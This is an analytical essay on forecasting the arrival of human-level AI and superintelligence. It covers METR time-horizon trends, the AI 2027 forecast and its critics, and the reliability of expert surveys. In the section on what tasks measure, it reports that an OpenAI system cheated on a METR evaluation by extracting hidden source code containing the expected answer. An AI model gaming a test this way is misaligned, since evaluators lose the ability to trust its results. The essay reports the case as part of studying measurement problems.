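P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half.

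OpenAI's GPT-2 had a time horizon of about 2 seconds in 2019, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). Sarma and colleagues put the long-run doubling time at about seven months, but METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 89 days for the period since 2024.

In November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, where Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading system, has a time horizon of about a working week, and that time horizons double every 3.6 months.

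Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines AI systems' scores on many benchmarks, or standard tests. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each system's ability together, so it can compare systems that never took the same tests. Epoch AI scored GPT-4 at 125.8 in March 2023, GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

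The two measures roughly agree. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, as a rule of thumb, a five-point gain on the index corresponds to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months. The agreement adds little support, though, because the rule comes from systems whose horizons METR had already measured.

### From twelve hours to a working month

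Suppose the 50% horizon was 12 hours in February 2026 and the target is a working month of 167 hours:

doublings needed = log₂(167 ÷ 12) ≈ 3.8

The wait is 3.8 times the doubling time, or about 11 months if the doubling time is 89 days, 15 months if it is four months, and 27 months if it is seven months. The same calculation gives dates for a working year of 2,000 hours and a 40-year career of 80,000 hours.

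| Doubling time | Working month | Working year | Career |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | Late 2027 | March 2029 |
| 4 months | May 2027 | Mid-2028 | May 2030 |
| 7 months | Spring 2028 | Mid-2030 | July 2033 |

METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. A horizon of 167 hours is about ten times that limit. METR had too few hard tasks. As it had noted in January, the newest systems failed relatively few of the tasks it gave them. When a system passes nearly every task, the estimate of the task length at which it succeeds half the time depends on a handful of failures.

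The November update reduced this problem by adding longer tasks. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon was about 40 hours in September 2026, horizons doubled 1.7 times in the seven months after February, or once every four months. That rate fits the middle row of the table. However, the rate is based on one data point from a new set of tasks, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the lengths of the added tasks as estimates.

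Changing the tasks can change the results substantially. When GPT-5 came out, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported that METR had estimated the model's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. On the tasks as revised in January 2026, METR's estimate for the same model was 3 hours 34 minutes, an increase of about two-thirds of a doubling.

### Several curves through the same points

The rows of the table differ only in how much past data they use. An exponential curve fitted to all the data since 2019 doubles every six or seven months, while one fitted to the data since 2024 doubles every three months. Forecasters who favour the recent rate need a reason to think that something lasting changed in 2024. One possible reason is that companies began to spend much more around then on reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system by rewarding successful attempts. But if the speed-up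 came from moving money into reinforcement learning, it may fade once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the budget.

The curve may also not be exponential. Growth towards a ceiling often follows an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential at first. At 1% of its ceiling, a logistic curve is about 1% below the matching exponential, a gap too small to show up in data this noisy. The measurements so far can't rule out that growth will start to level off in two years, or that doubling times will keep getting shorter.

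Evidence about the causes of progress would give a reason to prefer one curve. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that more computing power, more data and better algorithms produced most past progress, and that all three can plausibly keep growing at recent rates until 2030. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, faster than mobile phones spread in the 1980s (twofold a year) or solar capacity grew in the 2000s (1.5-fold). The paper cites a study of limits in electricity supply, chip production, data and the speed of communication between chips, which found that a training run 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's would probably be feasible by 2030.

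That is good evidence that the growth can continue for a few years, but it is not evidence about the 2030s or about whether people will choose to continue. MIRI's list of events that could break the trend included "disinclination", a loss of willingness to build machines more powerful than ourselves, which Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a real case from 2026, in which Anthropic's chief executive called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry and OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him.

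AI's own contribution to research could have the opposite effect. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's systems were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, mostly because of help from AI. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR also cautioned that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the later one look faster.

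### What the tasks measure

Because a test has to be easy to score, most of METR's tasks have an answer that a program can check. Companies can also train systems on problems with checkable answers, so the trend may describe the kind of work in which AI improves fastest.

METR's November tests included some work that needs judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Bostrom defines superintelligence as exceeding people in virtually all domains, so slow progress in a few of them would delay its arrival however fast time horizons grow.

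Even on checkable tasks, a system may pass without doing the work. METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI system released before Astra, and found that the result depended heavily on how it treated cheating. In one task, the system extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Without cheating, a system can still pass with work that people would reject. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* reports that human maintainers rejected half of the AI-written code changes that had passed a standard programming benchmark, because the changes were of poor quality or broke a project's conventions.

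Naam compares the benchmark trend with records of how AI systems perform for staff at two AI companies. The systems succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The task lengths inferred from capability scores were 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI.

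A fixed gap of that size would delay the forecast by only about 20 months, since a factor of 33 is about five doublings at four months each. Naam's more damaging claim is that the gap is widening, since OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implies. If this continues, the benchmark trend overstates real-world growth, and adding a fixed delay won't correct the forecast. Four months is a short period, though, and researchers may hand over messier work as they come to trust the systems, which would hide some of the improvement.

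### Reliability and the finish line

A worker who fails half the time is of limited use, especially if someone has to check every result, but the horizon is much shorter at higher success rates. For GPT-5, tdo gives 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Fitting METR's curve to those two figures gives a k of about 0.8 and a 99% horizon of about 30 seconds. This stretches the formula well beyond what METR tested, and a few faulty tasks would distort the result, but it shows how much the choice of success rate matters. The 99% horizon is about 280 times shorter than the 50% one, or eight doublings. If horizons double every four months and k stays the same as systems improve, reaching any given length takes 32 months longer at 99% than at 50%.

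The threshold is the hardest premise to defend. One person might say that human-level AI arrives when the horizon reaches a month, because a system that can finish a month-long project can do most jobs one project at a time. Another might set the threshold at the length of a career, because running a research programme for decades takes more than completing a series of month-long projects. In the table, the choice between these thresholds changes the forecast date by two to five years.

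Neither threshold gives a date for superintelligence. A time horizon measures the hours a person would need, so a task that no person could complete can't be placed on the scale. A system could have a horizon of 80,000 hours and still do only what a competent human could do in a lifetime. The Capabilities Index doesn't have this limit, but its points have no fixed meaning, and nobody knows which score would correspond to a superintelligence. A forecaster has to add an argument about takeoff to get from either measure to a date.

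### Would the trend have survived a different history?

When nobody knows what drives a trend, it is hard to judge whether it will last. Armstrong and Sotala proposed testing such a trend by imagining that history had differed in some way the forecast ignores. They call this counterfactual resiliency. According to the entry *Counterfactual resiliency*, a forecast can fail because a plausible change would alter the predicted event but not the data, or because it would alter the data, and so the forecast, but not the event.

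Armstrong tried the test on several trends in a 2012 post, *Non-causal models*. Kurzweil's law did badly. Its data include the whole history of life, so the curve would have changed if a few asteroid strikes had been different or if the eruption of the Toba volcano had wiped out early humans. More recent dates could also have been different, for instance if Charles Babbage had finished his mechanical computers in the nineteenth century. The date of superintelligence seems unlikely to depend on these events in exactly the way needed to keep Kurzweil's curve accurate.

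Moore's law did much better. Armstrong imagined Intel going bankrupt early, or a new chip design arriving years sooner, and saw no clear way for either to end the trend. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the trend depends mainly on a market economy and the absence of major catastrophes.

One reader of the post pointed out that Moore's law had about 25 observations behind it and some of its rivals only a handful, which might explain the whole difference. Another problem is that people find it hard to imagine breaking a trend they don't understand, so a trend could pass the test for that reason alone. Armstrong admitted not knowing what causes Moore's law.

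The test also relies on judgements about which histories are plausible, and those can be wrong. Armstrong argued that farming could easily have begun far earlier or later, which counted against one of Hanson's economic models because it uses the date when farming began. A reader replied that people invented farming independently in at least seven places within a few thousand years, after living as hunters for much longer, so its timing may have been less accidental than it looks. Armstrong and Sotala use the test to find the assumptions on which people disagree, and don't claim that it can refute a model.

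The upward direction of METR's trend looks resilient, but its rate, which determines the forecast date, depends on when investors became enthusiastic. If OpenAI had not released ChatGPT in 2022, and the rush of investment that followed had come three years later, AI systems would probably still have learned to do longer and longer tasks, since chips were getting cheaper and several laboratories were working on similar methods. But the doubling time would probably have been longer.

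AI systems could have exactly the same time horizons on software tasks even if research judgement needed a method that nobody finds until 2060. METR's data would look no different, but superintelligence could arrive decades later. This possibility undermines the step from month-long tasks to superintelligence, though not the extrapolation from 12-hour tasks to month-long ones.

### How AI 2027 turned horizons into dates

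*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes superintelligence arriving within about three years. Its supporting timelines forecast, by Eli Lifland, Nikola Jurkovic and the forecasting group FutureSearch, is the best-known attempt to turn time horizons into dates. One of its methods works as follows:

1. Start from the 80% horizon of early 2025, about 15 minutes.
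2. Choose the horizon at which an AI system could do the work of an AI company's best programmers, faster and more cheaply. The authors call such a system a superhuman coder.
3. Allow for the gap between benchmark tasks and real work.
4. Project the horizon forward, with AI itself speeding up the research along the way.

The forecast used a range of values for each uncertain quantity and repeated the calculation many times to produce a probability distribution over dates. A separate takeoff forecast covered the steps from a superhuman coder to superintelligence.

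Much depends on the shape of the curve in the fourth step. The authors gave substantial weight to ordinary exponential growth, but about as much to a faster curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, the total time for an endless run of doublings, counting the first, is:

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10T

Suppose the time horizon, meaning the length of tasks AI can complete, first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon would then grow from 15 minutes to a working month in about 28 months, to a career in 38, and to infinity in 45, even without any help from AI in speeding up research. If every doubling took 4.5 months, reaching a working month would take 42 months and reaching a career would take 82.

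In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the forecast that concentrated on this curve. Titotal complained that the starting horizon hardly affects the curve's predictions. If AI systems in early 2025 could manage only one-second tasks, a horizon 900 times shorter than the real one, the career horizon would come 44 months later on the exponential curve but only about four months later on the faster curve. The faster curve's predictions therefore depend almost entirely on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, rather than on METR's measurements. Titotal also argued that the curve fitted METR's past data poorly, and that the forecasters had not given enough reason for choosing it.

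Replying for the authors, Lifland conceded some mistakes but defended the general shape of the curve. He argued that each doubling of task length may require fewer new skills as tasks get longer. Someone who can run a one-year project has most of the skills needed to run a two-year one, whereas going from one-minute to two-minute tasks may require learning to plan. Another argument is that people can keep working on a problem indefinitely, so a system that matches them at every task length has an infinite time horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches.

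The endpoint argument correctly shows that if human-level AI in this sense ever arrives, the horizon must at some point outgrow every exponential. But this could begin in 2026 or in 2050, and the argument gives no reason to choose 10% over 2%. At 2%, the sum above becomes 50T, and the 45 months become almost 19 years. Titotal's criticism of the dates therefore still holds, even if the horizon does eventually outgrow every exponential.

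Early results did little to settle the matter, because a single new system moved the evidence from one side to the other. In August 2025 a commenter on tdo's post took GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes as strong evidence against the faster curve, which reached four hours at the end of that year. According to Naam, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, only a few months behind the curve.

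The forecast has since changed twice. In December 2025 a new model put the full automation of coding several years later, mainly because it assumed less help from AI before that point. An update in April 2026 moved the dates earlier again and used a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months. Both changes are reasonable responses to new evidence, but moving a date by years and then partly reversing the move within five months shows that the data constrain it only loosely.

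Whether people think the original scenario is on schedule still depends on which measure they use. In November 2026, thezvi judged from METR's study of Anthropic that progress was several months ahead of the scenario (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Naam looked instead at the length of tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google, and found that the scenario's projections were more than 100 times too high.

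## Surveys of experts and when their opinion counts as evidence

A forecaster without a trend or model she trusts can ask the people who work on AI. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take computers to show intelligence at an adult human level. The later surveys that matter most for forecasts of superintelligence are the one Müller and Bostrom conducted in 2012 and 2013 and a series that Katja Grace has led since 2016.

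### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

For *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people from four groups to take a survey, and 170 replied. The survey defined high-level machine intelligence as machines that could do most professions at least as well as a typical person. It asked by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that such machines existed, assuming that science continued without major disruption. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

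They also asked how likely it was that, once such machines existed, later ones would greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answer was 10% within two years and 75% within thirty.

| Group | Replies | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% |
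| Participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 75% |

The combined figures are skewed towards the views of the people most committed to the idea. Participants in the conferences on general intelligence sent 42% of the replies and were far more confident than the most-cited authors that superintelligence would soon follow human-level AI. Multiplying the combined medians (0.50 × 0.75) gives at least a 37.5% chance of superintelligence by 2070, while the most-cited authors' medians give at least 25% by 2080. These products are rough because the takeoff question did not specify when human-level AI would arrive, and respondents who gave the median answer to one question may not have given it to the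 other.

The medians also don't show how much respondents disagreed. Some named very late dates, which raised the mean year for a 50% chance to 2081. Twenty-eight people, about a sixth of the total, answered that the probability would never reach 90%. Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of their averages, which tends to make the 90% date too early.

Bostrom used the survey results in *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, the notes for an online discussion of the book, summarizes his view that such opinions are probably fairly inaccurate but suggest that human-level AI deserves attention. Bostrom also thought the respondents gave too little probability to late dates. The book uses the survey to show that human-level AI this century is a serious possibility, and makes its case for a fast takeoff with separate arguments. The book's date of 2040 comes from the survey's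 170 replies. Batin and colleagues, like Sotala, drew on surveys for their 2017 forecast.

### The AI Impacts surveys

Grace's organization, AI Impacts, surveys people who have recently published at leading AI conferences and, since 2023, in one journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds. AI Impacts collected responses for the latest round in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. The Hungarian business site Portfolio describes the results in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

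The surveys cover two milestones. High-level machine intelligence is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a much stricter definition than Müller and Bostrom's. Full automation of labour is reached when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply.

| Year of answers | Response rate | Even chance: all tasks | Even chance: all occupations |
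|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

Grace and colleagues calculate these dates from an average of the respondents' forecasts, although people often call them medians of the answers. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fit a smooth curve to each person's pairs, average the curves, and find the year in which the average reaches 50%. If one of two respondents gives a 90% chance by 2040 and the other gives 10%, the average reaches 50% in 2040, even though neither of them thinks the chance is 50%.

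The predicted date for all tasks moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between those last two surveys. The 2023 survey covered more conferences, but researchers from the original two answered much as the others did, so the added conferences don't explain the change. Predictions for 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Near dates have less room to move, but the difference suggests that respondents changed their minds more about the distant goal than about the steps towards it.

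The latest results appeared 21 months after respondents answered the survey. Portfolio adds that the sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts recruits from.

The median respondent in 2023 gave a 10% chance that AI vastly better than humans at all professions would exist within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 60% chance that it would exist within thirty. The median respondent also gave the argument for an intelligence explosion about an even chance of being broadly correct.

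Few pollsters ask directly when superintelligence will arrive. The news site Cybernews did in an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers, reported in Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). About 6% said superintelligence already existed, 21% expected it in six to ten years, and 13% thought it might take more than 25. As for AGI, 22% said it already existed. The poll is weak evidence about dates because the sample is small and the respondents disagree about what exists today.

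### How the wording changes the answer

A machine that can do every task can also do every occupation, since occupations consist of tasks. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. But it was 69 years later in 2023 and 56 years later in 2024.

Sarma and colleagues treat economic deployment as part of full automation, but this can explain the gap only if respondents ignored an instruction in both questions to "think feasibility, not adoption". Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, though they point out two other differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues undisrupted. Respondents also answered the question about all occupations after estimating automation dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after naming a job they thought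 would be among the last to be automated.

That last step may explain much of the gap, though nobody has tested this. Someone who has just thought of a job that seems almost impossible to automate will probably give a late date for automating all jobs. The phrase "every task" covers the same difficult work but doesn't make people think of it.

The researchers also asked about dates in two formats, assigning each respondent to one at random. In the fixed-probability format, people estimated how many years it would take for the chance of high-level machine intelligence to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-year format, they estimated the chance that it would exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. In 2023, the answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years in the fixed-probability format and within 34 years in the fixed-year format.

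One possible explanation is that the formats let people express doubt in different ways. In the fixed-year format, a doubtful respondent can answer 5%, 15% and 30% without saying when the chance will reach one half. The curve fitted to her answers then puts that date far in the future. In the fixed-probability format, she has to give the number of years until the chance reaches one half, and 20 or 30 may sound reasonable. Müller and Bostrom used fixed probabilities, so their date of 2040 comes from the format that tends to produce earlier dates.

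This difference of 17 years is larger than the 13-year change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The change over time is still informative, because AI Impacts asked the questions in the same way each time. But the surveys are much weaker evidence about when AI will arrive than about whether researchers now expect it sooner. Averaging the answers from the two formats gives a date between them but doesn't show which format is more accurate.

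Forecasters can also derive dates from researchers' estimates of past progress. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. Projecting those rates forward gave a median of 19 more years. Hanson had earlier asked a few researchers a similar question informally, and *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* reports that they commonly said the previous 20 years had covered 5% or 10% of the distance. At that rate, human-level AI would take centuries.

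### The Forecasting Research Institute and Metaculus

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and also questions superforecasters, generalists with unusually good forecasting records. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, both conditional on AGI arriving before 2100.

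The experts gave that condition an 80% chance. Combining the medians gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.80 × 0.50), so AGI becomes more likely than not only after 2050.

The 80% refers to the chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Predicting what a panel will say is not quite the same as predicting what will happen. A commenter on the panel's announcement, *Introducing LEAP: The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, raised this problem about an earlier question. The institute had asked what percentage of panellists would choose each of three scenarios as the best description of AI progress by 2030, and reported the answers as probabilities. But someone who expects 30% of the panel to choose a scenario may not think it has a 30% chance of coming true.

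Metaculus defines its milestones by specific tests. A "weakly general" AI has to pass a Turing test, answer questions about what a pronoun refers to, do well on a school mathematics exam, and learn an old Atari game quickly. A system could do all this and still be unable to do most jobs. The site's question about a stronger AI adds harder tests, including assembling a complicated model car from instructions.

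In July 2026, Metaculus's median dates were August 2028 for the weaker milestone and October 2032 for the stronger one. Grace and colleagues report that its median was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025, so the forecast moved much earlier and has since moved slightly later.

| What must exist | Who answered, and when | Even chance |
|---|---|---|
| A system that passes four tests of language, mathematics and game playing | Metaculus users, July 2026 | August 2028 |
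| A system that passes harder tests, including one of robotics | Metaculus users, July 2026 | October 2032 |
| Machines that do most professions as well as a typical human | Four expert groups, 2012–13 | 2040 |
| Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | Published AI researchers, December 2024 | 2042 |
| AI better than the 90th-percentile professional at non-physical work | Expert panel, spring 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
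| Machines that could do every occupation better and more cheaply | Published AI researchers, December 2024 | 2098 |

None of these milestones is superintelligence, and their dates do not follow their order of difficulty. Doing every task, including physical ones, is harder than doing only non-physical work, yet its date is eight years earlier. Differences in who answered and how the questions were worded must explain some of the spread.

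### The argument from testimony

We believe most of what we know about science because experts tell us, and it is often reasonable to do so without understanding their reasons. Applied to surveys, the argument runs:

1. AI researchers know facts that bear on when human-level AI will arrive.
2. This knowledge makes their forecasts more accurate than other people's guesses.
3. Their errors are independent enough to cancel out, at least partly, when we combine many forecasts.
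4. The researchers who reply have roughly the same views as those who don't.
5. So the combined forecast is evidence about the date.

Few people dispute that AI researchers know relevant facts, but this knowledge may not make them good at predicting dates, which is a different skill from building AI systems.

In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau compared professions to find out where expert judgement works. Livestock judges, astronomers and chess masters do well, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and parole officers do badly. He attributed much of the difference to the kind of work they do. Experts do better when what they judge stays stable, similar cases recur, and they find out whether they were right. They also do better when they can break the problem into parts and analyse it objectively.

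Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists who had long disagreed about expert intuition, jointly argued in 2009 that intuition becomes skilled under two conditions. The environment must contain signs that reliably go with particular outcomes, and people must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. An experienced fire commander may sense that a floor is about to collapse because he has seen many fires and soon learned each time whether he had read the fire correctly.

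Forecasting when human-level AI will arrive meets neither condition. It has never arrived before, so nobody has been able to learn which signs come first or practise on earlier cases. A researcher who predicts 2045 will wait decades to find out whether she was right. Kahneman and Klein also noted that professionals can be skilled at some parts of their work and not at others. A researcher who has run hundreds of experiments may be very good at guessing whether a training method will work, since she usually learns the answer within weeks, but she can't learn from those experiments how many more methods the field will need.

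These conditions apply mainly to intuition. Astronomers can predict an eclipse because they calculate it from a well-tested theory. AI researchers could likewise reason from measured trends, and their forecasts would then be as good as the reasoning. But the surveys leave little time for this. Müller and Bostrom told participants that their survey would take only a few minutes, and the AI Impacts survey takes about 15 minutes. In 2023, only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. Most of the answers are therefore probably quick judgements, which need practice and feedback to be reliable.

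A participant in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* compared AI researchers with excellent bakers, who know something about the future of the cake industry but might predict it less well than someone with a background in forecasting. Another replied that AI is too difficult for general forecasters to predict well without technical knowledge.

Comparing the two groups does not settle that dispute, but it shows where their views differ. On the Forecasting Research Institute's question, experts and superforecasters gave dates only three years apart, but they disagreed more about acceleration. In a pilot study that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, AI forecasting experts gave a 20% chance that, within the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. Superforecasters gave 8%. Whom we count as an expert may therefore matter more for forecasts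 of takeoff than for forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive.

### When a large number of opinions helps

Averaging many forecasts helps only if the forecasters make different mistakes. Suppose each person's forecast is typically wrong by s years, and the correlation between any two people's errors is r. With n people, the typical error of their average is:

error = s × √(r + (1 − r) ÷ n)

About 1,700 people answered the question about all tasks in 2023. If each was typically wrong by 20 years and their errors were unrelated, the average would be off by about six months. If the correlation between their errors were 0.3, the average would be off by about 11 years, and adding more respondents would barely reduce that.

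Nobody knows how correlated the experts' errors are, because nobody knows the right answer, but the correlation is unlikely to be close to zero. AI researchers train in the same methods, read the same papers and hear the same public predictions. The 13-year change in their forecasts after ChatGPT suggests that many of them responded to the same events. They may have been right to do so, since shared evidence can be good evidence. But if they overreacted together, averaging their forecasts would not remove the mistake.

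In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he tells them. Their agreement adds no evidence beyond his own opinion, because they would agree with him even if he were wrong. Another expert's agreement is evidence for a claim to the extent that she would have been less likely to agree if the claim were false. AI researchers disagree widely, which shows that they do not simply repeat one another. But their opinions are only partly independent, so 1,700 of them are much weaker evidence than 1,700 fully independent opinions would be.

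Goldman also asked how a layperson can choose between experts when she cannot check what they know. She can look at their arguments, how many other experts agree, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their past record. Most of these give her little help with the surveys, because respondents supply dates without arguments, their credentials are in AI research rather than forecasting, and no one has a record of predicting human-level AI or superintelligence.

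Bias from personal interests is hard to identify because experts with a stake in AI often also know more about it. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading AI companies. Company staff may know more, since they work with unreleased systems, but their money and careers also depend on rapid progress. The interviews cannot separate these explanations. Concern for reputation may instead make forecasts more cautious. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson suggested that some of his colleagues remember the field's failed promises and avoid bold predictions to stay respectable.

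### Do believers answer more often?

Hubert Dreyfus refused to take part in Müller and Bostrom's survey. He called the questionnaire biased and said that "any discussion of imminent super-intelligence is misguided". If other sceptics also stayed away, the results would overstate how common early forecasts are among experts.

Müller and Bostrom wrote personally to 28 people who had not replied, to check whether non-respondents expected later dates. Only three answered, and Dreyfus was not one of them. Two of the three were among the most-cited authors, and these two expected human-level AI earlier than the rest of that group. Müller and Bostrom found no sign that non-respondents expected later dates, but three people are too few to show much either way.

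AI Impacts has better evidence on whether disapproval of the topic kept people from completing its survey. According to its *FAQ*, the 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and respondents could receive $50. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. Of those who answered at least one, 95% reached the end, so few can have left in disapproval partway through.

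The response rate of 15% is normal for a large survey of specialists, but the results could still be biased if the other 85% hold different views. Some groups replied less often than others. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that authors with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted, and women were about 66% as likely. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were 84% as likely, and they expected high-level machine intelligence sooner, so correcting for their lower response rate would make the forecast date earlier.

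Suppose half the survey's respondents expect human-level AI by 2047. If people with that view were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, only a third of those invited would hold it. If they were three times as likely, a quarter would. In a discussion of the results, *Survey of 2,778 AI Authors: Six Parts in Pictures*, one commenter found a threefold difference in response rates implausibly large, because the survey was presented as being about progress in AI, which gave people no obvious reason to select themselves so strongly. A twofold difference would still matter, and the evidence on non-response doesn't rule it out.

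AI Impacts also looked separately at respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the risk of human extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. This is good evidence that committed believers did not produce the risk estimate. It is weaker evidence about the forecast dates, since someone can expect AI soon without worrying about it.

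These checks don't address selection into the field itself. People who think human-level AI is impossible or centuries away may be less likely to become AI researchers, and even a survey that every researcher answered would miss them. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* estimates the size of this effect by comparing people who work on general intelligence with other AI researchers. It concludes that selection could plausibly shift the median by a few decades, because the first group's public predictions resembled those of the more optimistic half of the second group. But people closest to the work may also understand it better, so the comparison doesn't show which group is right.

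### Better than a layperson's guess

Grace replies to critics that governments and companies have to act on some view of the future. A government that decides not to regulate AI because human-level systems seem far away has made a forecast. She argues that the guesses of many relatively well-informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unstated guess. She adds that the survey forecasts are rough estimates and that there is little reason to think they are highly reliable.

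This reply succeeds against someone who rejects the surveys but trusts a hunch. Like the experts, a layperson lacks practice and feedback on this question, and she knows less about AI. If she gives human-level AI almost no chance before 2100, she should be troubled that so many researchers disagree, even after allowing for considerable selection effects.

Expert surveys give a forecaster little reason to prefer 2042 to 2060, because changing the question's format moves the date by about that much. The surveys are even less useful to a forecaster who has already studied measured trends. The researchers who answer have seen many of the same trends, so if she treats their opinion as separate evidence and adds it to her own extrapolation, she partly counts the trends twice.

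## A forecast built from borrowed evidence: Batin and colleagues, 2017

Many people who write about the effects of future AI need a date for its arrival but have no survey or trend of their own, so they borrow someone else's. *Artificial Intelligence in Life Extension* (Batin, Turchin and colleagues, 2017), a paper about medicine, does this. Mikhail Batin and Alexey Turchin work for a Russian foundation that promotes life-extension research. With three co-authors, they asked how each of three levels of AI could help people live longer.

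Narrow AI, which does one kind of task, could search for drug combinations that slow ageing and for measurements that show whether the drugs work. Human-level AI could act as a personal physician and connect directly to the brain. Superintelligence might move minds into computers or replace the body's cells with tiny machines, bringing the chance of dying close to zero.

People alive today can benefit from the last stage only if they live long enough. Someone who was 40 in 2017 will be 60 in 2037 but 85 in 2062. Batin and colleagues add that she may need to live only until longevity escape velocity, which could come before superintelligence. The longevity researcher Aubrey de Grey uses this term for the point at which life expectancy rises by more than a year every year.

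### Dates from two surveys

Batin and colleagues write that, according to one survey, most scientists expect human-level AI and then superintelligence before 2100. They cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, so the survey is Müller and Bostrom's. The survey supports the claim about human-level AI, since the median respondent gave it a 90% chance of arriving by 2075.

The claim about superintelligence takes more work, because Müller and Bostrom didn't ask about 2100. The medians in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* imply a chance of between 50% and 90% for human-level AI by 2070. Multiplying by the 75% chance that superintelligence follows within 30 years gives between 38% and 68% for 2100. For the most-cited authors, who gave only a 50% chance of superintelligence within 30 years, it can't exceed 50%. (The calculation leaves out takeoffs that start early and last longer than 30 years.)

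Batin and colleagues also use a stricter standard than the survey did. They define superintelligence as AI that surpasses people in all respects, not only in most professions, and exceeds the intelligence of human civilization as a whole. AI would presumably take longer to meet this standard.

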